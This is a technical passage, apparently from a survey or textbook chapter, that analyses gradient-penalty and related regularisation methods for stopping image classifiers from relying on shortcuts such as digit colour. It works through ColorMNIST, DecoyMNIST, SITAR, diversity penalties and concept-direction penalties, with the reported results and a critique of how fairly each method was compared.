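The outputs are within 0.001 of +5 and −5 and depend on colour alone, but the curve is almost flat at both ends. The colour-direction derivative of a red digit is about −0.009, and its square is about 0.00008, compared with 100 for the linear colour solution. Judging by the derivative, turning the digit green would lower the output by about 0.009, but it actually lowers it by 10. The variance of the gradients across channels is also close to zero. A network can therefore lower its loss under either penalty by making its output flat around each training colour and steep in between, where there are no training images.

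Erion and colleagues make a similar objection to gradient penalties, saying that they change the decision boundary locally but often leave the network's underlying decisions as they were. Expected gradients cover the steep part, because the blends between a red digit and a green one pass through r = 0, and the attributions for such a pair must add up to the full difference of 10. But at each shared pixel the red and green derivatives are opposite, and so are the differences between the two images. The red and green attributions are therefore equal, and the penalty on their variance is zero for a classifier that uses only colour.

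## The ColorMNIST experiment in which gradient penalties failed

In 2020, Rieger and colleagues tested several of these penalties on ten-colour MNIST with inverted test colours. They trained the same network in four ways: with the ordinary loss, with the squared-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, with a penalty on expected gradients, and with their own method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP).

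The network was small and standard even then, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The convolutional layers had 20 and 50 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and each was followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small area. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 10,000 and averaged the accuracies over thirty runs. They also measured the time and memory used by all four methods on DecoyMNIST, where the misleading cue is a grey patch in a corner of the image.

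| | No penalty | Squared gradient | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-colour MNIST, inverted colours | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |
| DecoyMNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Time per pass through the training data | 4.7 s | 11.2 s | 17.8 s | 17.1 s |
| Peak GPU memory | 0.027 GB | 0.046 GB | 0.046 GB | 0.068 GB |

The squared-gradient penalty made no difference on coloured digits. We would expect this from the linear example in the previous section, because a colour detector spreads its weights over more pixels than a shape detector and so has smaller squared gradients.

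The 10.0% for expected gradients is no improvement either. Rieger and colleagues tried two versions, one penalising the attributions of sampled pixels and the other penalising the variance of those attributions across the colour channels. Neither version beat 10%, and both reached it only when the penalty was so strong that the network predicted the same digit for every image.

The linear example showed that the channel-variance version of the penalty can favour colour. Both versions are zero when a network's output is constant, which probably explains why the strongly penalised networks ended up with constant outputs.

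In Rieger and colleagues' measurements, CDEP used 2.5 times the memory of ordinary training, while the squared-gradient penalty used 1.7 times and was faster than CDEP. These results are less favourable to CDEP than the paper's claim that it needs only a small, constant amount of extra memory while gradient penalties more than double the requirement. The paper reports that CDEP's advantage appears when one freezes the early layers of a network and retrains only the last ones. Computing a gradient penalty still requires backpropagating through the frozen layers to the input, which CDEP does not require.

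### Why the corner patch was easy to remove

All three penalties scored between 97% and 99% on DecoyMNIST, so the gradient penalties can work against some shortcuts. Rieger and colleagues point out that the DecoyMNIST patch is always in a corner and does not overlap with any other feature, so a mask can cover it without covering the digit's strokes. No mask can separate colour from shape in this way, because they share the same pixels.

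*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a variant with a 4-by-4 square in all four corners, which lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Feedback masks on only 189 training images taught the network to ignore the corners and brought accuracy back to within 1.7 points of the original.

The two tasks also have different baselines. Without a penalty, the network classified 60% of the DecoyMNIST test digits correctly, so it had already learned a good deal about shape. On ColorMNIST with inverted colours, it classified almost none correctly.

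### How CDEP works

The contextual decomposition behind CDEP follows a group of input values forward through the network:

1. Choose the group. For coloured digits it is a single pixel.
2. Send the pixel's part and the rest of the image through the network side by side. In a layer of weighted sums, the weights simply act on each part separately. A ReLU unit needs a rule for dividing its output. One such rule credits the pixel with what the unit would output from the pixel's part alone, and gives the difference from the actual output to the remainder.
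3. At the last layer, each class score is β + γ, where β is the pixel's contribution and γ is everything else, including any effect that the pixel has only in combination with others.
4. Add λ times the distance between β and its target, which is zero here, to the training loss.

Doing this for every pixel would take too long, so Rieger and colleagues sample pixels for each batch, favouring positions that often contain ink in the training set.

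A small example, which does not come from the paper, shows what the penalty changes. Take two pixels with red values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8. A simple colour detector adds them:

f = x₁ + x₂ = 1.8

The pixels contribute 1 and 0.8. A detector for the combination could instead be

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

which is twice the smaller of the two values, or 1.6. On its own, the first pixel gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the second gives 0.8 − 0 − 0.8 = 0. The whole output belongs to the combination, so the CDEP penalty is zero, compared with 1.8 for the colour detector. The squared-gradient penalty ranks the two the other way round. The input gradient is (1, 1) for the sum and (0, 2) for the combination, so the penalties are 2 and 4.

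A network that can only use combinations of pixels can still use colour. The combination detector above responds to two red pixels and ignores two green ones. A network could detect colour well by adding up hundreds of such pairs from all over the digit, even though no single pixel contributes anything on its own. Penalising pairs as well would prevent this, but a short piece of stroke is also a group of neighbouring pixels, so the penalty would begin to remove shape information too.

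Before comparing the scores with the target, Rieger and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It is unclear which scores the softmax runs across. If it ran across the ten classes, the total distance from zero would always be one and the penalty would have no effect. Presumably it compares β with γ for each class, in which case the penalty pushes β below γ instead of towards exactly zero.

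### Why 31% is a partial success

If the CDEP networks always followed either colour or shape, they followed shape on slightly under a third of the test digits. That is well above the 10% accuracy they would get by always giving the same answer, and accuracy rose as the researchers increased λ. Both results suggest that the penalty was reducing the networks' reliance on colour. But the networks still misclassified most of the digits, almost all of which an ordinary grey-scale classifier gets right.

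*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) criticises CDEP's method as task-specific and detached from the explanations that a user would see. Such a user would look at a heatmap of important pixels and correct it. In the paper's example, a network classifies a 0 in the colour of the training 9s as a 9. The heatmap highlights the digit's pixels, as it should for a network that uses shape, so the user has nothing to correct. Someone must already know that colour is the problem to write CDEP's rule about single pixels.

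This objection applies equally to masks. Stammer and colleagues call the DecoyMNIST patch a visual confounder because it occupies its own region of the image, and they call colour a non-visual confounder. They argue for describing a scene by the attributes of its objects, so that a user can tell the network never to use colour.

Stammer and colleagues' description of 31% as only a slight improvement is harder to assess. Their own simple network reached 100% in training and 23% at test, compared with 0.2% for the unpenalised network of Rieger and colleagues. The gain over 23% is slight, but they describe their test colours as "shuffled or inverted" without saying which produced that figure. A shuffle can leave some digits in their training colours, and if two of the ten digits kept theirs, a network that relied only on colour would score about 20%.

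### How fair the comparison was

Rieger and colleagues ran the rival penalties themselves while promoting their own method, CDEP. They searched the same range of λ for every penalty, but a squared gradient and a CDEP score are on different scales, so a value that is weak for one may be far too strong for another.

They also report each method at its best λ, chosen on a validation set, but don't say what colours the validation digits had. For expected gradients, the table reports constant networks, which would have been eliminated if the validation digits had their training colours. Shifted colours therefore probably influenced the choice of λ, at least for expected gradients. If they also did so for CDEP, its 31% is the best result obtainable with shifted data, and a researcher who had only the training colours might do worse.

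By the same logic, the 0.2% for squared gradients is odd. A large enough λ should make this network constant too, and its best score would then have been 10%. Either λ = 10,000 was still too weak, or the researchers chose λ differently for this method. The linear example suggests that a stronger penalty would not have helped.

The result is also limited because the experiment used only one small network. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) measured how much changing the colour altered the output of classifiers trained on digits with class-dependent colours. The effect was stronger in a large residual network than in one with two convolutional layers, so reliance on colour may be worse in bigger networks. It is unknown whether the penalties would also do worse in them.

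Rieger and colleagues also did not test the two penalties that favour shape in the linear example, which are the variance of the raw gradients across channels and the colour-direction penalty. The failure of the penalties they tested is no evidence against these two.

### Later results on the same digits

The closest thing to an independent re-run is in *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023). One table lists the familiar 31.0% for CDEP. Another, which compares several test sets, lists 23.4% on inverted colours and 37.4% on random ones, and the main text does not explain the discrepancy. In both tables, CDEP does better than no penalty and far worse than a shape classifier.

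The paper's own method also penalises gradients, but inside the network. It uses a large pretrained network to find a direction in the last convolutional layer that represents colour, then penalises alignment between that direction and the gradient of a loss at this layer. This reached 41.8% on inverted colours, and 50.9% with an additional explanation loss based on the work of Ross and colleagues. Gradient penalties can therefore help on coloured digits, but it seems to matter a great deal whether the penalty can target colour separately from the pixels that carry it.

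Gupta and colleagues also built TextureMNIST, where the digit's texture predicts the class in training and is random at test. Texture shares its pixels with shape, as colour does, and networks trained with the squared-gradient, expected-gradients and CDEP penalties all scored between 10% and 11.4%. These low scores may reflect collapsed networks instead of reliance on texture, so they don't clearly support the shared-pixel explanation. The unpenalised network scored exactly 11.35%, the share of 1s among the MNIST test digits, on four different test sets, so it was almost certainly answering "1" every time. The squared-gradient network scored the same 11.35%.

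Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, report 64.9% on ColorMNIST, averaged over five runs. They use a vision-language model to locate the digit, extract a thin band along its outline, and train the network to concentrate its heatmap on this band. The pixels in the band are still coloured, so a network could concentrate its heatmap there and still classify by colour. It may matter that they trained on the heatmap loss alone for the first 11 of 30 passes, when classifying by colour would not have lowered the loss. Their figures for CDEP and the squared-gradient penalty exactly match those of Gupta and colleagues on both ColorMNIST and DecoyMNIST, and appear to be copied rather than rerun.

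A network can score much higher with help from varied colours. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) describes a student network trained only on digits whose colours fully predicted the class. The student learned to reproduce the explanations of a teacher network trained on randomly coloured digits. When the researchers swapped the colours among the digits, the student's accuracy fell by only 1%. The teacher had already learned to ignore colour from its own training images, an opportunity that the networks of Rieger and colleagues did not have.

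### Whether input gradients show what a network uses

All these gradient penalties assume that the network relies on input values with large gradients. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, using a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

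The trained networks were right on 99.99% of test images, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their answers, so they were clearly using the digit. Yet their input gradients were large in both the digit and the line pattern. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients in the line pattern became small.

Feature leakage occurs when the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. Suppose, for example, that each image has five positions, one holding a signal of +1 or −1 and the other four holding zero. The classifier f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ is always right. But its gradient for the image (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which does not show that the third position decided the answer.

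A linear classifier cannot avoid this leakage, because its gradient is the same for every image. A nonlinear network's gradient could single out the position that holds the signal in a given image, but Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur there too. They show that, for data of this kind, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a maximum-margin solution whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can appear and zero elsewhere. The ordinary networks they trained on such data behaved the same way. Networks trained to withstand small worst-case changes to the input did single out the right position, and on BlockMNIST their gradients highlighted only the digit.

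On photographs, the pixels with the largest gradients can even be less useful for classification than those with the smallest. Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size, then trained one new network on the top-ranked pixels and another on the bottom-ranked ones. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever each network got less than 40% of the pixels. For simple fully connected networks, however, the top-ranked pixels were clearly better on photographs of house numbers, and on FashionMNIST the ranking was about as good as a random one.

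These findings undermine heatmaps more than penalties. A gradient in the line pattern means that a tiny change there would alter the class score, even if removing the whole pattern leaves the decision unchanged. A penalty can reduce this sensitivity, but some of it may be harmless or even useful, since the same pixels hold the digit in other images. Measuring how a classifier behaves under a distribution shift tests its reliance on a feature more directly. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses this test to check a new attribution method. The researchers train shape classifiers on scenes where wall colour predicts the label, reverse that link at test time, and compare the loss of accuracy with the method's scores.

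### Gradient penalties act only near the training images

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder version of DecoyMNIST in which leakage could matter. Half of each image contains the digit, and the other half contains a simple coloured decoy that indicates the label. The halves swap places at random, so the same pixel may belong to the decoy in one image and the digit in another. At test time, the decoy instead indicates a random wrong label.

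An unpenalised network scored 15.1%. The squared-gradient penalty, with a mask on the decoy half of every training image, raised this to 72.5%, far below the 99% it reached on the original corner patches. CDEP scored 14.5%, the lowest of all the methods. Here too, researchers with a competing method ran the comparison, and CDEP did much worse than in its inventors' own tests. Heo and colleagues suggest that the much larger decoy explains the difference. The squared-gradient score also varied with the settings, ranging from 39% to 64% in a separate series with λ between 5 and 1,000.

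Training with the squared-gradient penalty made the gradients in the decoy half tiny, but it also shrank those in the digit half, and the typical ratio between the two was still about a quarter. Heo and colleagues attribute this to excessive smoothing. Feature leakage would have a similar effect, because a network that recognises digits in either half would tend to stay somewhat sensitive to both.

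Their main criticism is that a gradient penalty constrains the network only at the training images, as the tanh classifier in the previous section illustrated. They trained a small network on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was the shortcut. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical near each training point, as it should be, but it curved in between, so a large vertical move could still change the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

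They also prove a version of this for functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Even if the derivative along the shortcut is zero at every training point, the function can still change along the shortcut between those points. Making that change small requires assuming a very smooth function, which may be too smooth to fit the useful feature well.

Their alternative is to change the masked pixels by larger amounts during training and require the classifier to give the right answer for the worst change found. On the harder DecoyMNIST, this scored about 68% by itself and 96.9% with the squared-gradient penalty. The two may help each other because the worst change is hard to find when there are hundreds of irrelevant pixels, and the gradient penalty reduces the sensitivity that the search misses.

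Locality could also have contributed to the 0.2% on inverted colours. But the linear colour detector in the previous section fails without any such effect, so that result is not enough to distinguish the two causes. One test would be to recolour a digit in small steps, from its training colour to the inverted one, and record the class scores. If the scores changed steadily from the first step, the penalty would have left the network sensitive to colour even at the training images. Scores that stayed flat at first and then jumped would mean that the penalty had worked only there.

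## Gradient regularisers that treat colour and shape separately

The penalties in the ColorMNIST experiment acted on pixel values, which depend on both colour and ink. Targeting colour is easier when separate numbers describe colour and shape. For a digit of a single colour, the ink-mask formula separates the two, and the colour-direction penalty in pixel space relies on it. No such formula exists for photographs, so a network has to learn the separation from examples.

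### SITAR: noise on the coordinates that predict the label

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, propose a method called SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization). It trains an autoencoder and a classifier together:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a short list of numbers, the code. For each coordinate j it gives a mean μⱼ and a spread, and the program draws the value zⱼ from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.
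2. A decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. Its loss is the rebuilding error plus β times a term that pulls the coordinates towards independent standard normal distributions. With a large enough β, different coordinates tend to describe different properties of the image.
3. The program scores each coordinate by the size of its correlation with the label y, which gives vⱼ = |corr(μⱼ, y)|.
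4. It adds noise in proportion to the score, z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + α · vⱼ · eⱼ, where eⱼ is a fresh standard normal number and α sets the overall strength.
5. The classifier f has to predict the label from the noisy code z̄. A second term, λ · (f(z) − f(z̄))², penalises any difference between its outputs for the clean and the noisy code.

At test time the classifier receives the means without noise. The scores come from the labels alone, so nobody has to specify which property is the shortcut.

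Pal and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify colour by training the autoencoder without labels on two-colour MNIST, with colour matching the label on 90% of the images. One coordinate scored about 0.72. Changing only that coordinate changed the digit's colour and left its shape mostly intact, while changing low-scoring coordinates altered its shape but not its colour.

### Why the noise acts as a gradient penalty

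Write gⱼ for the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to coordinate j. For small noise, the score changes by roughly

f(z̄) − f(z) ≈ Σⱼ gⱼ · α · vⱼ · eⱼ

Squaring this sum produces products of the form eⱼ · eₖ. Their average is 1 when j and k are the same coordinate and 0 otherwise, because the noise values are independent. The average of the second term in step 5, leaving out λ, is therefore

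E[(f(z̄) − f(z))²] ≈ α² Σⱼ vⱼ² gⱼ²

This is a squared-gradient penalty with a separate weight for each coordinate. The weight is about 0.52 for a coordinate that scores 0.72 and 0.01 for one that scores 0.1, so the same sensitivity is penalised 52 times as heavily in the first as in the second. The product α · vⱼ serves the same purpose as the mask in the penalty of Ross and colleagues. A mask over the code can separate colour from shape if colour has its own coordinate, which no mask over pixels could do.

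The noise also affects the prediction loss ℓ. Its first-order effect averages to zero, which leaves

E[ℓ(f(z̄))] ≈ ℓ(f(z)) + (α²/2) Σⱼ vⱼ² (ℓ″ · gⱼ² + ℓ′ · hⱼ)

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score, and hⱼ is the curvature of the score along coordinate j. Pal and colleagues prove the version for several classes. They also chose a classifier with smooth units, since in a ReLU network the curvature is zero almost everywhere and the last term would vanish.

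In this one-score version, ℓ″ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It is at most 0.25, so the gradient penalty from the prediction loss is at most an eighth as strong as the one from the second term with λ = 1. The penalty from the prediction loss also shrinks as the classifier becomes confident.

This may explain why accuracy on reversed colours fell back to the level of ordinary training when Pal and colleagues set λ to zero but kept the noise, a result that seems odd given the theorem. Suppose that red digits lie near +1 on the colour coordinate and green ones near −1, which gives the coordinate the variance of 1 that the autoencoder aims for. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.72 pushes only about 8% of them across zero. The noisy coordinate still matches the label for about 83% of the training images, compared with 75% for shape, so a classifier trained only to predict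 well under this noise should keep using colour.

Noise of this size is too large for the small-noise formula, so SITAR can detect a reliance on colour that the derivative alone would miss. The earlier classifier, 5 · tanh(5r), avoided gradient penalties because its output was flat around each training colour and steep in between. If r is the colour coordinate, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.00001 for a red digit at r = 1. With the actual noise, the average squared change in output is about 7, because some of the noisy codes land on the green side.

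### Results on two-colour digits

Pal and colleagues varied how often colour matched the label in training and kept the same settings throughout. The test colours reverse this link, and the 0.0% accuracy in the last row is possible only if colour contradicts the label on every test image.

| Colour matches label in training | Ordinary, same link | Ordinary, reversed | SITAR, same link | SITAR, reversed |
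|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

In the last row, two rival methods that give extra weight to training images that are difficult for a first network also scored 0.0%, because no training image contradicted the shortcut. At 90%, one of them, Learning from Failure, reached 69.6%, close to SITAR's 71.5%.

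SITAR's accuracy hardly changes when the colours are reversed, so its classifier makes little use of colour in any row. But it is worse at identifying the digit group than the accuracies in the table suggest, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. A classifier that identifies the group correctly in a fraction q of cases has an accuracy of 25% + 50% × q. With uninformative colour, the ordinary network's 74.4% therefore corresponds to the right group about 99% of the time, and SITAR's 68.8% to about 88%. Some of that loss may come from classifying a compressed code, not from the noise.

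Pal and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time. With equal noise on every coordinate, accuracy on reversed colours did not improve. With no noise (α = 0), it was about 10%. They describe this as the level of ordinary training, but the ordinary network in their main comparison scored 27.3%. The noise-free classifier takes an autoencoder's code as input, so it may behave differently from that network.

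Accuracy also fell to about 10% with a small β and rose towards 75% with values of 1 or more. Small values leave the code entangled, with several coordinates each carrying some colour. If the colour signal is spread evenly over k coordinates, each coordinate's correlation with the label shrinks by a factor of √k, and so does the classifier's gradient along it. The total penalty on colour, the sum of the k terms vⱼ² gⱼ², is then k times smaller. With four coordinates, it falls from 0.52 to 0.13 times the squared gradient along the colour direction. Entanglement also adds noise to any shape information mixed into those coordinates.

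### Is the most correlated coordinate the shortcut?

SITAR assumes that the coordinates most correlated with the label carry the shortcut. The design of two-colour MNIST guarantees that this is close to true. Colour follows the noisy labels, so at a 90% match a coordinate that encoded colour perfectly would have a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while one that encoded the digit group perfectly would reach only 0.5.

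The label noise halves the score of every shape coordinate but does not change the colour coordinate's score. With correct labels, a shape coordinate that now scores 0.3 would score 0.6. Colour might still score highest, because the autoencoder is not trained to put the digit group, an arbitrary split between 4 and 5, on a single coordinate. SITAR would then work because colour is simple and shape is spread across coordinates, not because shape predicts the label poorly. Repeating the experiment with correct labels would show how much the method depends on each factor.

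CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a better test of this point. Pal and colleagues trained on only blond women and non-blond men, so gender and hair colour predicted the label "blond" equally well. Changing the highest-scoring coordinate in their CelebA code mainly altered the apparent gender and left hair colour largely unchanged.

The assumption fails when the intended feature is the simple one. If a single measurable property of a tumour correlates with the diagnosis at 0.9 and scanner type correlates with it at 0.5, SITAR gives the tumour property more than three times the penalty weight. The row with uninformative colour is a mild case of this, because only the shape coordinates are left to receive much noise.

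### Photographs and tissue slides

For photographs, Pal and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and shortcut. In the first experiments, every training image followed the shortcut. On the blond-hair task, SITAR reached 58.9%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary training and 54.4% for Chroma-VAE, an earlier method that confines the shortcut to one part of the code and discards that part. When the task was to predict attractiveness and smiling was the shortcut, SITAR reached 61.0%, compared with 15.3% for ordinary training and 53.1% for Chroma-VAE.

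SITAR did much worse on Waterbirds, where the classifier must tell water birds from land birds and the background is the shortcut. Working from pixels, it reached 31.0 ± 1.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 23.9 ± 2.1% for ordinary training. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier still followed the background most of the time in that group. Pal and colleagues blame the autoencoder, because a background covers much of the picture and is hard to isolate in a few coordinates.

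Replacing the pixels with features from a pretrained ResNet-50 gave 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. However, this second experiment used the standard training set, which includes some birds on the wrong background. With those exceptions available, SITAR had only a small advantage over a simple method that retrains with more weight on misclassified images, which reached 86.7%. The researchers also chose the model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing the shortcut for those images.

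Camelyon17 consists of tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Staining and scanners differ between hospitals, which gives the network a cue unrelated to tumours. On slides from two hospitals absent from training, SITAR scored 83.3 ± 2.1% and ordinary training scored 81.6 ± 0.6%. The gap is smaller than SITAR's variation between runs, so it could be due to chance.

### Rewarding the use of both colour and shape

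Another approach is to give the network colour and shape as separate inputs and make sure it uses shape. *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (Gat, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) splits each coloured digit into three colour values and a grey image, which amount to the colour vector and the ink mask. It adds a loss term that is large when the network ignores either input.

To measure how much an input matters, they disturb it with random noise and compare the new prediction with the original one. Let F be the cross-entropy between the two, which depends on the noise. Its functional entropy is

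Ent(F) = E[F · log F] − E[F] · log E[F]

where E averages over the noise. This is zero only if F is constant, meaning that the noise in this input makes no difference to F. The logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate from a few samples, so Gat and colleagues use a known inequality, Ent(F) ≤ ½ I, where

I = E[ ‖∇F‖² / F ]

is called the functional Fisher information and ∇F is the gradient with respect to the disturbed input. The training loss becomes

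prediction loss + λ · (1/I(colour) + 1/I(shape))

If I is 10 for colour and 0.01 for shape, the bracket is 0.1 + 100. Raising the shape value to 1 reduces it to 1.1. This regulariser therefore favours larger gradients, whereas the earlier penalties suppressed them. Because I is only an upper limit on the entropy, raising it does not guarantee that the entropy rises. In the experiments, however, the gradient versions did slightly better than terms computed directly from the entropy or the variance.

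The training digits had colours drawn around a mean for each class, and the test digits were grey. An ordinary network ended training at 41.1% accuracy on the grey digits, and weight decay raised this to 47.3%. The new term gave 96.2%, close to the 98.5% of a network trained on grey digits. Replacing ‖∇F‖²/F with the squared gradient alone also gave 96.2%.

The ordinary network reached 98.3% accuracy on grey digits at its best point in training and came to depend on colour afterwards. Usually the dependence on colour comes first. Separating colour from shape may explain the difference, because colour then enters as three numbers and loses the advantage of appearing in every inked pixel.

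Grey test digits have no misleading colours, so they cannot show whether the network has stopped using colour. The loss prevents it from stopping completely, because 1/I(colour) grows without limit as the network's sensitivity to colour approaches zero. Gat and colleagues found that after training with their term, colour still had some influence, though less than shape. On reversed colours, that influence would push the network towards wrong answers, and grey accuracy doesn't measure how often it would cause an error.

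They also tried the term on photographs of dogs and cats without splitting the images. After training on bright dogs and dark cats, accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats rose from 79.2% to 94.7%. With the two groups swapped, it rose from 65.5% to 88.1%. This version doesn't distinguish colour from shape, but the earlier linear example may explain why it helps. A penalty on squared gradients favoured colour there, so a reward for large gradients would favour shape. This explanation is tentative because real networks can also enlarge their gradients by scaling up their outputs.

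### Training several models that must differ

The choice between colour and shape can also wait until after training. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers at once on the same data and penalise them for having similar input gradients:

loss = Σᵢ (prediction loss of model i) + λ · Σ ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x)

The second sum runs over all pairs of different models and all training images, and the dot multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large when two models respond to the same input values in the same way. Someone then has to pick the model that uses the intended feature, for example with a small set of shifted data or by looking at the gradients. Teney and colleagues argue that this outside information is always needed, because when two features predict the label equally well in the training data,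 there is no way to tell from that data which one is right.

Their clearest test uses collages of four small grey pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four predict the label in training. For each test set, the researchers randomised three of the four pictures, so that only one still predicted the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set. In the last row, each network was trained on collages in which only one picture predicted the label.

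| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models, squared-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 32 models, diversity penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models, diversity penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One useful picture in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

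The ordinary models all used the digit and ignored the other pictures, whatever their random starting weights. Penalising the size of each model's own gradient did not change this. With the diversity penalty, different models specialised in different pictures, and the best model for house numbers scored only about 51% on the digit test.

The four pictures occupy separate regions, as the corner patch and the digit did in DecoyMNIST. Colour and shape share their pixels, which could make the method much less effective. In the linear example, the colour solution and the shape solution use different pixels, so the product of their gradients is zero, while two copies of the colour solution have a product of 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the colour and shape pair over the two copies. But two colour detectors can also reach zero if each uses a different half of the shared pixels. With 100 shared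 pixels, up to 100 colour detectors can have no overlap.

Teney and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained their models one after another. Each new model used a different pixel of the same digit instead of moving to another picture. Training all the models together solved this on the collages, but they give no results on coloured digits. The supplement to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* explains that they tried two-colour MNIST and dropped it as "ridiculously simple and unrealistic", because the ink is already in one channel or the other, so no network has to learn to separate the colours. That objection also applies to SITAR's best results, since an autoencoder should easily learn a separate coordinate for colour when colour already has its own channel in the dataset.

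Gains on photographs were smaller. On BAR, a set of photographs in which the setting reveals the activity, the best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. A plain squared-gradient penalty reached 67.0%. On PACS, which tests whether a network trained on some visual styles can classify another, the average for the best model rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. These figures are for the best models as chosen using the test data. The researchers also tuned the penalty strength on shifted test data, and say they found no reliable way to tune it without such data. As a check, they used the model that did best on PACS art images to detect horses and people in a different dataset. It scored 79.7 for area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary model.

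### Penalising a direction inside the network

If someone can label which training images contain the shortcut, a penalty can target it directly. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, look for the shortcut in the activations of a trained network, which are the outputs of its units at some layer. They represent it as a direction h, pointing from the average activations of images without the shortcut to the average of those with it. Then they train the later layers for ten more passes with the extra loss

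Ω = (Σₖ hₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ)²

where aₖ is the activation of unit k. This is the counterpart of the colour-direction penalty, with a direction learned from examples in place of a formula. The earlier layers have to stay frozen, because changing them would change what h represents.

The method used to compute h affects how well the penalty works. A common method is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weights as h. If a shortcut raises the activation of unit 1 only, but units 1 and 2 share the same random variation, the best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel that variation. Its weights then point along (1, −1), although the shortcut moves the activations along (1, 0). Dreyer and colleagues added known shortcuts to images and compared the real change in activations with each estimated direction. In a VGG-16 network, the difference between the two groups'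 average activations had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the real change, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the linear classifiers it was below 0.6, and penalties based on them restored less accuracy.

The table shows VGG-16 accuracy on test images that contain the shortcut. The input-gradient column gives results for the squared-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, with a mask over the shortcut.

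| Shortcut and images | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | Concept-direction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brightness, X-rays of hands | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Hidden pattern in the lowest bits, skin lesions | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Printed date, ImageNet | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar, CelebA faces | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

Brightness is the closest of these to digit colour. The task was to estimate a child's age group from an X-ray, and the researchers brightened a fifth of the training images in one age group. Brightness affects the whole picture, so the mask had to cover all of it, and the input-gradient penalty could not distinguish the brightness from the bones. The researchers used validation images to set the strength of this penalty, and the resulting value of only 0.05 left the network practically unchanged. The concept-direction penalty raised accuracy on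 brightened X-rays almost to the 78.8% that the network scored on normal ones, without lowering that figure.

Shifting every image's activations along h to the average level of unbrightened images, with no penalty, is much simpler and did nearly as well here, at 77.4%. The penalty was more reliable across networks and datasets, and on CelebA the shift brought the VGG-16 down to 60.8%. The penalty also takes less compute than one on input gradients because it only needs derivatives back to a late layer. It added about 20% to the VGG-16's training time, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty.

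Like any gradient penalty, this one constrains only small changes, and brightening an X-ray is a large one. This weakness should matter less here because the penalty is applied late in the network. In a ResNet-18, the last convolutional layer is followed by little more than averaging and one weighted sum, so the derivative changes little as the activations move along h. With that network, accuracy on brightened X-rays rose from 46.3% to 74.2%, but accuracy on normal X-rays fell from 75.1% to 71.1%. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on skin lesions without the hidden pattern fell by more than five percentage points. Dreyer and colleagues expect such losses when the direction h also carries some useful information.

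### Penalties that suppress useful features too

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies this side effect in a linear model. The model's inputs are features that experts know to be relevant, other useful features that nobody has identified, and shortcuts. The penalties act on the weights of the unidentified features and the shortcuts, which the researcher cannot tell apart. In a linear model the weights are the input gradients, so the results are also relevant to gradient penalties.

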